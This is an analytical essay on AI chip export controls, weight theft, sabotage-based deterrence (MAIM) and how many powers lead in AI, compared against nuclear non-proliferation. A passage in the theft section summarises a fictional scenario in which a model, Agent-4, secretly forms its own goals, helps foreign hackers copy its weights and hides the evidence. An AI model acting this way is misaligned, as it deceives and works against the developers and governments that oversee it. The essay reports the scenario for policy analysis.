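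This is a forecast, made within days of the rule taking effect, and Moonshot has an interest in persuading officials on both sides that it needs foreign chips. GLM-5.5 is already late, but one of the sources attributes the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, which are separate from the chip rules. The government has not settled whether the chip controls work either, and in April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would require the State Department to report on the question, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026).

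### Do controls teach China to do without?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Smugglers evade them, developers find ways to use less computing power, and countries gain as much from spreading AI through their economies as from building the largest model. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals.

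DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limit in the 2022 rules and which were legal while those rules were in force. Its success is therefore weaker evidence against chip controls than it may seem. It shows that a skilled team could do well with nearly the best chips, but not how well the team would have done without them. Better methods also help American companies, which can apply them to many more chips.

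A newer example is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026 while GLM-5.5 was delayed. Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If other tests confirm that, the company has found a way to get more from scarce chips, as Chatham House would predict. But Z.ai had wanted to release a model with roughly three trillion parameters, and it might have gained more by using the new design at that size.

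The other way around the controls is to use Chinese chips. Chinese factories lack EUV machines, so they have to print fine patterns with older equipment, exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects, so the factories get fewer good chips from each silicon wafer. Huawei also got some of its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC by ordering them through other design companies. The November 2026 rule restricts such orders by making it harder for factories to treat an unfamiliar designer's chip as exempt.

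Companies can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips, each about a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, was faster overall than Nvidia's rack of 72 but drew about four times as much power. China can generate the extra electricity more easily than it can make five times as many chips.

Chinese-made chips now dominate the Chinese market, according to James, but this is partly because Beijing restricts imports. Chinese companies still rent American chips, which suggests that domestic ones remain too scarce or too weak for their needs. The think tank CSIS concludes in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals and have clearly sped up China's search for self-reliance.

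That search began before the controls. In 2014 China adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. Lifting the controls would therefore probably not end the search, though it might give Chinese buyers less reason to support domestic suppliers while those suppliers are still inferior. Washington has to weigh the years of delay against the help the controls give those suppliers in finding customers.

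### The two regimes compared

| Criterion | Fissile material | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | At least twenty countries have built or acquired centrifuge technology | One company makes EUV machines, and another makes nearly all AI processors | Chips |
| Detectability | Processing leaves radioactive traces, though a centrifuge plant is easy to hide | Chips emit no radiation, though large data centres are conspicuous | Fissile material |
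| Substitutes | None for a nuclear explosive | Older chips, rented chips and better methods | Fissile material |
| Fixed threshold | A few kilograms per bomb | None; the requirement depends on the task and the date | Fissile material |
| Civilian demand | Small for HEU and separated plutonium | Millions of chips a year, mostly for ordinary business | Fissile material |
| Shelf life | Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years | Chips serve for frontier training for about four years | Chips |
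| Copying the product | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone who holds the weights can copy a model | Fissile material |

Chip controls are helped by concentrated supply and by how quickly chips become outdated, but the second factor also means that the controls have to keep working. Relaxing them for a year can give a rival most of a new generation of chips, whereas a state that obtains plutonium can keep using it without getting more every few years.

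Most of the other differences make fissile material easier to control than chips. The lack of civilian demand is especially important, because it lets governments refuse a buyer without much harm to ordinary commerce. It also makes possession suspicious. Few companies have a good reason to own highly enriched uranium, but 1,000 AI chips might belong to a bank, a university or a film studio.

Chip controls also get much less help from buyers' restraint than fissile-material controls did, because nearly every government and large company wants AI. Most states that never seriously tried to build a bomb had security guarantees or saw little need for one, so nuclear suppliers had to stop only a few determined buyers.

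### The argument for treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues make the fullest case for using chip controls to slow the spread of AI. They argue that computing power largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and combined scores on standard tests. Governments can't easily contain ideas or data, but chips are physical objects that pass through a few factories. States have already controlled materials that could be used to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

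The correlation is less useful for this purpose than it sounds. The models' training compute varied about a thousandfold, so the correlation can be very high even if two models with the same compute differ a great deal. It also compares models with one another and doesn't establish how much compute a particular ability requires, an amount that falls every year as methods improve.

Unlike current American policy, their proposal aims mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They think superpowers should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominance. China would be a partner in this plan. The United States paid to secure loose nuclear material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they suggest that it could likewise encourage China to guard its AI chips, since neither country would benefit if terrorists got them.

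Both Cold War superpowers supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Current chip controls are closer to the Western embargo on selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. The United States is trying to slow China, which makes it harder to ask China for help in restricting smaller buyers.

### Objections and replies

AI Frontiers argues, for three reasons, that non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the bomb was the most geopolitically important use of nuclear technology. No AI input can be kept from others the way plutonium and enriched uranium can. A single old bomb can transform a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

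AI's wide range of uses is a strong argument against copying nuclear controls in full. A ban on chips would deprive hospitals and manufacturers as well as armies, and companies in the country imposing it would lose sales. Thresholds can reduce this harm. The November rule, for example, does not restrict small Chinese customers, although a threshold that exempts a hospital may also exempt a criminal group.

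AI Frontiers argues that chips are harder to withhold from other countries than nuclear material, pointing to large-scale smuggling and expecting China to learn to make comparable chips. Both concerns are reasonable, but the difference is smaller than it suggests. General Groves could not gain control of all the world's uranium, and many countries later learned to build centrifuges. Export controls still slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers accepts that they can slow the spread of AI. Its criticism applies mainly to the hope that a government could restrict the technology permanently.

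Leaks alone are a weaker objection to chip controls than to nuclear controls, because the value of AI increases gradually with computing power. A state with 90 percent of the material for one bomb has no bomb, so a small leak that supplies the rest can give it the whole deterrent. A chip control that stops half of a rival's purchases still reduces the number of models the rival can train and run. Leaks are a more serious problem if the danger is a specific ability that requires little computing.

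AI Frontiers would rather build on existing bodies, such as those that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. These could help companies and governments that want to use AI safely, but they would do little to stop a government or criminal that does not. Chatham House instead proposes several layers of control: limits on the compute available for training, limits on who can query a model and how much, and identity checks for cloud customers. A rival would find it harder to evade all of these than just one, but none would affect a model whose weights anyone can download and run at home.

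### What would verification add?

Chip controls are easier to enforce if officials know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues would first require sellers to apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Trusted buyers could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips with the declared list.

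Such a registry would need to be very accurate. If records were wrong for only 0.1 percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, about 20,000 chips would be in doubt. That many H100s could complete a training run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Measurement error causes a similar problem for inspectors at large reprocessing plants.

Location checks could catch chips that have left the permitted country. A trusted server sends a chip a question and times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

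greatest possible distance by fibre = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds, and a smuggler can't make the signal travel faster. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another computer near the server.

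This method locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. It can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia without revealing that an engineer in Shanghai is using it, so it doesn't replace checks on cloud customers.

| Measure | What it could establish | What it could miss | Readiness, on the account of Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and licences | Who should hold each chip | Transfers that nobody reports | Existing agencies could start quickly |
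| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Remote users | Possible through firmware updates |
| Expiring permission to operate | Whether a chip still has authorisation, with shutdown if it doesn't | Chips whose protection someone has broken | Can build on security features in chips such as the H100 |
| Cameras and inspections | Whether declared chips are still on site | What the chips are computing | Familiar methods, but they need staff and access |
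| AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies | Whether a site is building a prohibited model | Errors or tampering in the inspecting AI | Speculative |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the firmware measures as a supplement that would reduce smuggling but not end it. Chips already in use might lack the necessary protection, but companies replace them often enough that better designs could spread within a few years. In April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

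Politics may be a greater obstacle to chip controls than engineering. American officials have struggled to inspect even licensed buyers in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chip. If an American authority could locate or switch off a chip, Chinese buyers would have a stronger reason to choose a domestic one. Chip inspections in China would probably need a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

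### Could controls stop a rival from training?

Chip controls could stop a country with few chips, but not China. Even excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and they can make more at home. Controls can only make China's frontier training runs less frequent and slow the research behind them.

Chip controls have so far affected capability less than the gap in chips would suggest. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips would need methods about two years ahead of the rival's to match it, but the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by only a few months. Followers can copy successful ideas and concentrate their chips on a few large training runs. They have also rented or smuggled chips that the controls were supposed to deny them.

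Rented computing is probably the most important of these gaps to close, because it gives Chinese companies access to the newest chips in large, well-run clusters. If the November rule survives and BIS enforces it, Moonshot's forecast of a year between major releases is a plausible guide to how it would affect the most exposed companies. Larger companies with their own data centres should suffer less. A delay of several months would not prevent a rival from training models, but it could matter if AI progress were very fast.

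### Could controls limit how many copies a rival runs?

Chip controls are most useful for limiting how many agents a rival can run, because each running agent uses part of a chip's capacity. On the earlier estimates, 100,000 GB200s could run about 90,000 to 440,000 frontier agents. If a government kept those chips from a rival, the rival could run that many fewer agents, whether it had trained, stolen or downloaded the model.

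Better methods let a rival run more agents on the same chips, but they do the same for the leader. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival's number of agents low relative to the leader's, even as that number grows.

American rules have often restricted chips for running models less than chips for training them. The H20 was well suited to running models, and the licences for H200s allowed sales to China of up to half the number shipped to American customers. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could have sold China 500,000, which would have increased the AI computing power that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025 by more than half. Running models also suits Chinese chips better than training does, since a company can divide the work among many small sites without fast links between them. The limits on high-bandwidth memory may therefore matter most, because every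 chip that runs a large model needs fast memory, including Huawei's.

### Could controls keep dangerous models from small groups?

A terrorist group or criminal gang is unlikely to assemble the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model, and a good registry would make that harder still. But such a group doesn't need to train one, because a single server of eight H100s, which rents for about $16 an hour, can run Kimi K2.6. No export rule could track every group of eight chips among the millions in ordinary use, and the November threshold is nearly a hundred times higher.

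Nuclear controls work much better than chip controls against small groups. A terrorist can't buy or rent a few kilograms of plutonium, and a finished bomb can't be copied as model weights can. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models were gaining users around the world by July 2026. Once someone has downloaded such a model, chip controls can restrict only the few chips needed to run it.

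Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that chip security isn't enough. They also want companies to protect their weights against terrorists and rogue employees, check the identity of customers who use the most dangerous abilities, and test safeguards before release. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban would do more than chip controls to keep small groups from gaining those skills, but it would need the agreement of China, whose companies publish the strongest open models and are the main target of the American controls.

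## What do theft and leaks do to the number of leading powers?

Chip controls limit how many copies of a model a rival can run. Stealing weights lets the rival run a better model on the chips it has, so theft helps a state most when it already has plenty of chips.

Suppose state A has 100 units of computing power, B has 20 and C has 1. A also has the best model, and B's and C's models do half as much useful work per unit. A's output is then 100, B's is 10 and C's is 0.5. If B steals A's model, B's output doubles to 20, but A's is still five times as large.

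Economists use a simple formula to estimate how many firms really compete in a market, and it can also count leading powers:

effective number = 1 / Σ s²,

where s is each state's share of the total output. The result is 1 for a complete monopoly and 2 for two equal powers.

| Event | Output of A, B and C | Effective number of powers |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 100, 10 and 0.5 | 1.21 |
| B steals the model | 100, 20 and 0.5 | 1.40 |
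| C steals the model | 100, 10 and 1 | 1.22 |
| The model leaks to everyone | 100, 20 and 1 | 1.41 |
| B steals the model and A doesn't notice | 100, 20 and 0.5 | 1.40, but A still believes it is 1.21 |

This calculation assumes that a better model only does more of the same work. A strong model can also do tasks that a weaker one can't do at any scale, so stealing it can give the thief abilities it didn't have before. The calculation also leaves out armies and nuclear weapons. Russia has few AI chips, but it could still destroy American cities after any theft or leak.

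### A rival with many chips

China is the obvious example of B, although Epoch AI estimates that the actual ratio of American to Chinese computing power is about seven to one. A stolen copy would be as good as the original from the day China got it running, and China could immediately use it to run millions of agents.

Whether stolen weights would make China the leader's equal depends on the task. When many agents search the same software for flaws, each added agent tends to find fewer new ones, so a state with a fifth of the leader's agents might find most of what the leader finds. The leader would keep a bigger advantage in economic output, where extra agents probably keep adding value for longer. China also has engineers who could improve the copy, so it might stay near the frontier after the theft.

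Stealing a public American model would change the number of leading powers very little, because the best public Chinese models are only a few months behind. The number could change considerably if someone stole an unreleased model that was much further ahead.

### A state with few chips

If C steals the model, its AI is as good as A's but can do only 1 percent as much work. The number of leading powers therefore stays the same, even though one more actor holds the model. C might become much better at hacking or weapons design, which need few copies of the model, but it couldn't match A's research or economy.

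C could also pass the model to a state with more chips. Banerjee assumes that only countries already competing to build the most advanced AI would buy a stolen model. If C sold its copy to B, the outcome would be the same as if B had stolen the model.

A small nuclear arsenal can do more for a weak state than a few thousand AI agents, because a handful of bombs may be enough to deter a much stronger enemy. Nobody knows whether the agents could do the same. The enemy can't be sure what they would achieve, and it could defend itself with many more agents of its own.

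### A leak to everyone

After a public leak, every state has an equally good model, so the ranking depends on chips. The effective number of powers is almost the same as after a theft by B alone, since nobody except B has enough computing power to affect it much. The leak mainly matters because criminals and terrorists get the model too.

A government that had stolen a model would probably not publish it. Banerjee points out that doing so would reveal the theft and harm the government diplomatically. Publishing the model would also help the government's rivals.

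*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017), which predates today's language models, examines what happens when AI developers release source code and publish algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be able to build AI close to the state of the art. A leak of weights goes further because it also supplies the finished model.

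Bostrom expects close competition to make AI harder to control. Suppose a developer finishes a very capable system and needs six months to build and test its safety controls. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but one with close rivals may lose its lead to a less careful developer by waiting. The same problem arises if the safe version is a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

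He doubts that having many AI systems would ensure that the others could contain one that got out of control, because systems built from the same template may all have the same flaw. This objection applies even more strongly to copied weights. If five states run the same stolen model, a flaw that makes it disobey one government could make it disobey them all.

Bostrom also considers who would gain from openness. If hardware is the bottleneck, influence will tend to go to those who already have wealth and power, because money buys computing power and governments can partly control it. If hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group might find it and overtake everyone else. Chips were still scarce in late 2026, so a leak then would probably have favoured rich states and companies.

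### A theft that nobody discovers

An undiscovered theft by B has the same immediate effect on quality and scale as one that A discovers, but A continues to act as if it had a long lead. A doesn't tighten its security, so B may be able to steal the next model too. A may also pause for safety tests because it believes B is far behind.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a theft in a fictional scenario. An American company's best model, Agent-4, has secretly developed its own goals. It uses its work on the company's security to let Chinese hackers copy its weights and to hide the evidence. The American government later finds signs of the model's disloyalty and orders the company to shut it down. By then a Chinese company has used the copy to improve its own AI, and the United States falls behind. American intelligence notices the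 sudden Chinese progress without knowing the cause, and the president moves most of the company's computing power to a domestic competitor to catch up.

The story depends on a model that schemes against its owner, but an unsuspected copy would be dangerous even without such scheming. Any state that slows down while a rival secretly has a copy of its best model gives up more than it realises.

Economic theory gives this concern some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. It finds that a high risk rules out perpetual racing, but that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a careful pace. A stolen model is a hidden capability. Once states know that thefts can go undetected, they may distrust an agreement to slow down even if nobody has stolen anything.

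### The theft in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that forecasts a Chinese theft in detail. In the scenario, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's hackers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once. China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one while OpenBrain improves its security. They wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

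OpenBrain notices the transfer. The American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. Its spies regularly get algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia can make little use of them because it has no notable AI project.

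By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and working at half its pace. American companies have 70 percent of the world's computing power and China has 10 percent, but OpenBrain has only 20 percent. Because China has put almost all of its computing power under DeepCent, the leading American project has just twice as much as the leading Chinese one. The White House has a plan to seize other companies' data centres and raise OpenBrain's share to 50 percent, which would produce the five-to-one ratio between A and B. The number of leading powers depends on how each country divides its chips as well as how many it has.

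The scenario's main premises can now be compared with estimates from Epoch AI, Raschka and the Financial Times.

| Premise | *AI 2027* | Estimates available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of AI computing power | About 12 percent in mid-2026 | About 10 percent of that sold since 2022; Chinese companies owned 5 to 9 percent at the end of 2025 |
| China's lag | About six months | Three months for its best public model; unknown for unreleased models |
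| Security at the leading American company | RAND's level 3 by mid-2026 | At or just below level 3 |
| Other American companies | Three to nine months behind the leader | Some much closer; OpenAI released a rival to Claude Mythos Preview 16 days after its announcement |
| Chinese research | Merging into one state-directed project from mid-2026 | Several competing companies, some of which publish their weights |

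The scenario's figures for computing power and security have been largely accurate, but its account of how each country would organise its AI industry has been less so. With several American companies close to the frontier, a thief can target the one with the weakest security. But as long as Chinese companies compete with one another, the company that received the copy would control only part of China's chips. A theft in late 2026 would probably have made China an equal more slowly than in the scenario, unless the government then merged the companies.

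The timing was always uncertain. According to the scenario's website in November 2025, 2027 had been the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, but the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. Specialists seemed more certain about the theft, as Dean reports a strong consensus in a poll of security professionals that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

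Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American company made an advance in 2028 as large as Mythos Preview, China would not match it until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for their slightly lower quality by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces.

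Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mainly on chips and distillation. It cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It cites a study that found stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. None of its three groups of policy proposals addresses weight theft.

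That omission matters because theft would be most rewarding in the future that Anthropic prefers. Stealing the best public model gains a few months in a close race, but two years if the leader is two years ahead. The thief might still not become an equal, because it would have only an eleventh of the computing power, but the American advantage would then depend almost entirely on scale. In August 2026 Anthropic itself said that no frontier developer could withstand the most capable state attackers.

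Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025, and argues that China would be more willing to cooperate if it were far behind. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China has good reason to want an arms control treaty because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement. A lead gives a country time for safety and diplomacy, but its leaders still have to decide to use the time that way.

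*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses Anthropic of "unfounded confidence" in its opinions. Anthropic's commercial interests are another reason for caution, since the controls it recommends would hold back its competitors. But Bostrom made much the same argument about close races before Anthropic existed.

### Does the prospect of theft discourage racing?

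If a rival can copy a model soon after its developer finishes it, the rival shares the benefit without paying for the work. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that easy theft makes winning the race less valuable and losing it less bad.

A short derivation shows how this works. Let S be the value to a state of having the most advanced AI alone, N the value of its position if only the rival has it, and E the value if both have it. If the loser copies the winner's model with probability θ, then winning is worth (1 − θ)S + θE and losing is worth (1 − θ)N + θE. The benefit of winning over losing is therefore

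(1 − θ) × (S − N).

If theft is certain, this benefit is zero and neither state has a reason to hurry. Better security lowers θ and makes the race more worthwhile.

The formula assumes that a copy makes the two states equal, but a winner with five times as many chips would still have a large advantage after the theft. It also assumes that the two sides' models are equally easy to steal. Dean forecasts that China will reach the highest level of security a few months before the United States, partly because it will have concentrated its AI research in one place. If so, American leaders could not count on copying a Chinese breakthrough.

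Jordan notes in *Peter Jordan's quick takes* that companies keep spending enormous sums on models that states could almost certainly steal, contrary to what this argument predicts. One likely reason is that companies earn money by running models for customers, and a foreign thief with few chips can't take much of that business. American competitors would face lawsuits or prosecution if they used stolen weights. The threat of theft should therefore affect governments more than companies, because governments care about losing a military advantage even if companies lose no customers.

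A leader that expects theft may also respond in ways that make competition more dangerous. It can keep its best models secret, which protects them but leaves other states unsure what it has. It can shorten safety tests to stay ahead of the next theft. It might even use its advantage against a rival before the rival gets a copy.

The risk of theft probably makes a race less attractive, because the leader could lose exclusive control of its model. After a theft, the two sides are probably closer in capability, and each has more reason to fear the other's next step. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, the theft of Agent-2 adds to the sense of an arms race and leads to retaliation.

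Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose another way to weaken the motive for racing. They blame the race on the belief that the first state to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they argue that coming second would be less frightening if countries were more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances. Like easy theft, resilience reduces the harm of losing the race, but it does so without giving terrorists a copy of the model.

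### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state could answer a rival's bid for dominance by spying and covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centres. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist rather than calling for attacks.

Stealing weights can serve the same purpose as sabotage. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* says that theft is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft destroys nothing, so it might be less likely to start a war. But it doesn't slow the frontier as sabotage does, because it leaves the leader's project intact, and it gives a second state the same dangerous model.

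Wildeford and Delaney think the possibility of theft weakens the case for MAIM. If China could steal whatever the United States built, no American lead would last long enough to justify an attack. They also doubt that MAIM's threats would work as nuclear threats do. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and much of the work is hidden, so it is unclear when a rival should respond. A threat to attack a data centre may also not be believable, because the other side could retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons.

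Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this comparison misunderstands the proposal. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, so the victim has to know who attacked and still be able to strike back. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, which requires neither. They propose fully automated AI research as the main red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce an AI far beyond human ability, which would give rivals time to interfere.

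*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to frontier AI development, objects that this red line comes too late. Companies are automating their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross it. MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. It notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a training run is corrupted, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. In the simulated crises MIRI describes, China and the United States often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

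Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on defence, which would slow its research even if nobody attacked.

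The threat also depends on good intelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. The same spies who could steal a model could also find out how advanced it is. A country that shuts them out protects its weights, but its rivals may then have to assume that its AI is dangerously advanced.

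Better security against theft could also raise the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if projects became very hard to hack or disrupt, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

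Sabotage that delays a major power by a few months could decide whether a rival catches up, so the rival may think it worth the risk. The critics are probably right that sabotage can't stop a determined major power for good.

### A check on power or a danger to everyone?

Some people see copying as protection against domination by one government or company. Soviet espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly by perhaps a year or two, and the theft of a model could likewise shorten an AI monopoly. When Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, he similarly argued that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, and more likely that many people's wishes will shape the future.

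The opposite view is that every copy adds someone who might misuse the model. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes attack easy and defence very hard, such as an engineered organism that anyone can release but nobody can contain. Deterrence works on a government with territory and people to lose, but it may not work on a terrorist group or a person who wants the disaster. An eventual release becomes harder to avoid as more independent groups get the technology. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain sells access in July 2027 to a model so good at designing biological weapons that officials think terrorists could destroy civilisation if they had its weights.

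The effect of a theft or leak depends on who gets the weights. A second major power can restrain the first because it has the chips to compete, and it is itself vulnerable to retaliation. A small group with one server can't restrain a superpower, but it might still cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues make roughly this distinction. They consider it implausible that companies can keep their weights safe from a superpower, and they think publishing a dangerous model may be worse than losing it to a rival superpower.

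Even a theft by a single major power is a poor way to create a balance. The thief decides who gets the model, and the recipient may be no more trustworthy than the original owner. The victim also cannot be sure that the model will spread no further, since a second set of guards now has to protect it. Two governments that wanted a balance could create one more safely by agreeing on limits or sharing access to a model under supervision, though either would be hard to negotiate.

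### When would a copy come too late?

A lead is decisive if its owner can turn it into a lasting advantage before a rival catches up. If T_use is the time needed to do that, T_own the time until the rival builds a similar model, and T_copy the time until it steals one and gets it running, the condition is

T_use < min(T_own, T_copy).

Public models are only a few months apart, so T_own is short. The condition could still hold if T_use were even shorter, and automated AI research is the most plausible way for that to happen. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's view that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI.

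In the *AI 2027* forecast, for example, AI has sped up OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25-fold and DeepCent's 10-fold by August 2027. At OpenBrain's rate, two months produce as much algorithmic progress as people would make in about four years without AI. DeepCent would need five months to make the same progress. A short lag could therefore mean a large gap in ability, which a two-month-old copy of the model would not close.

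The leader would still have to act on its advantage. It might use its AI to disable the rival's data centres, or to make its own networks so secure that nobody could steal another model. Either would make later copying much less useful. A rival with many chips could perhaps recover if it stole the model while this was still under way, but a state with few chips could not run enough copies to catch up.

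The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. An AI monopoly could be different if the leader's advantage kept growing by itself. But the leader would face rivals who already had nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think those rivals could probably protect enough of their arsenals to survive a first strike, even one planned with superior AI. If so, a lead of a few months could bring great economic and military advantages without letting the leader dictate terms to another nuclear power.
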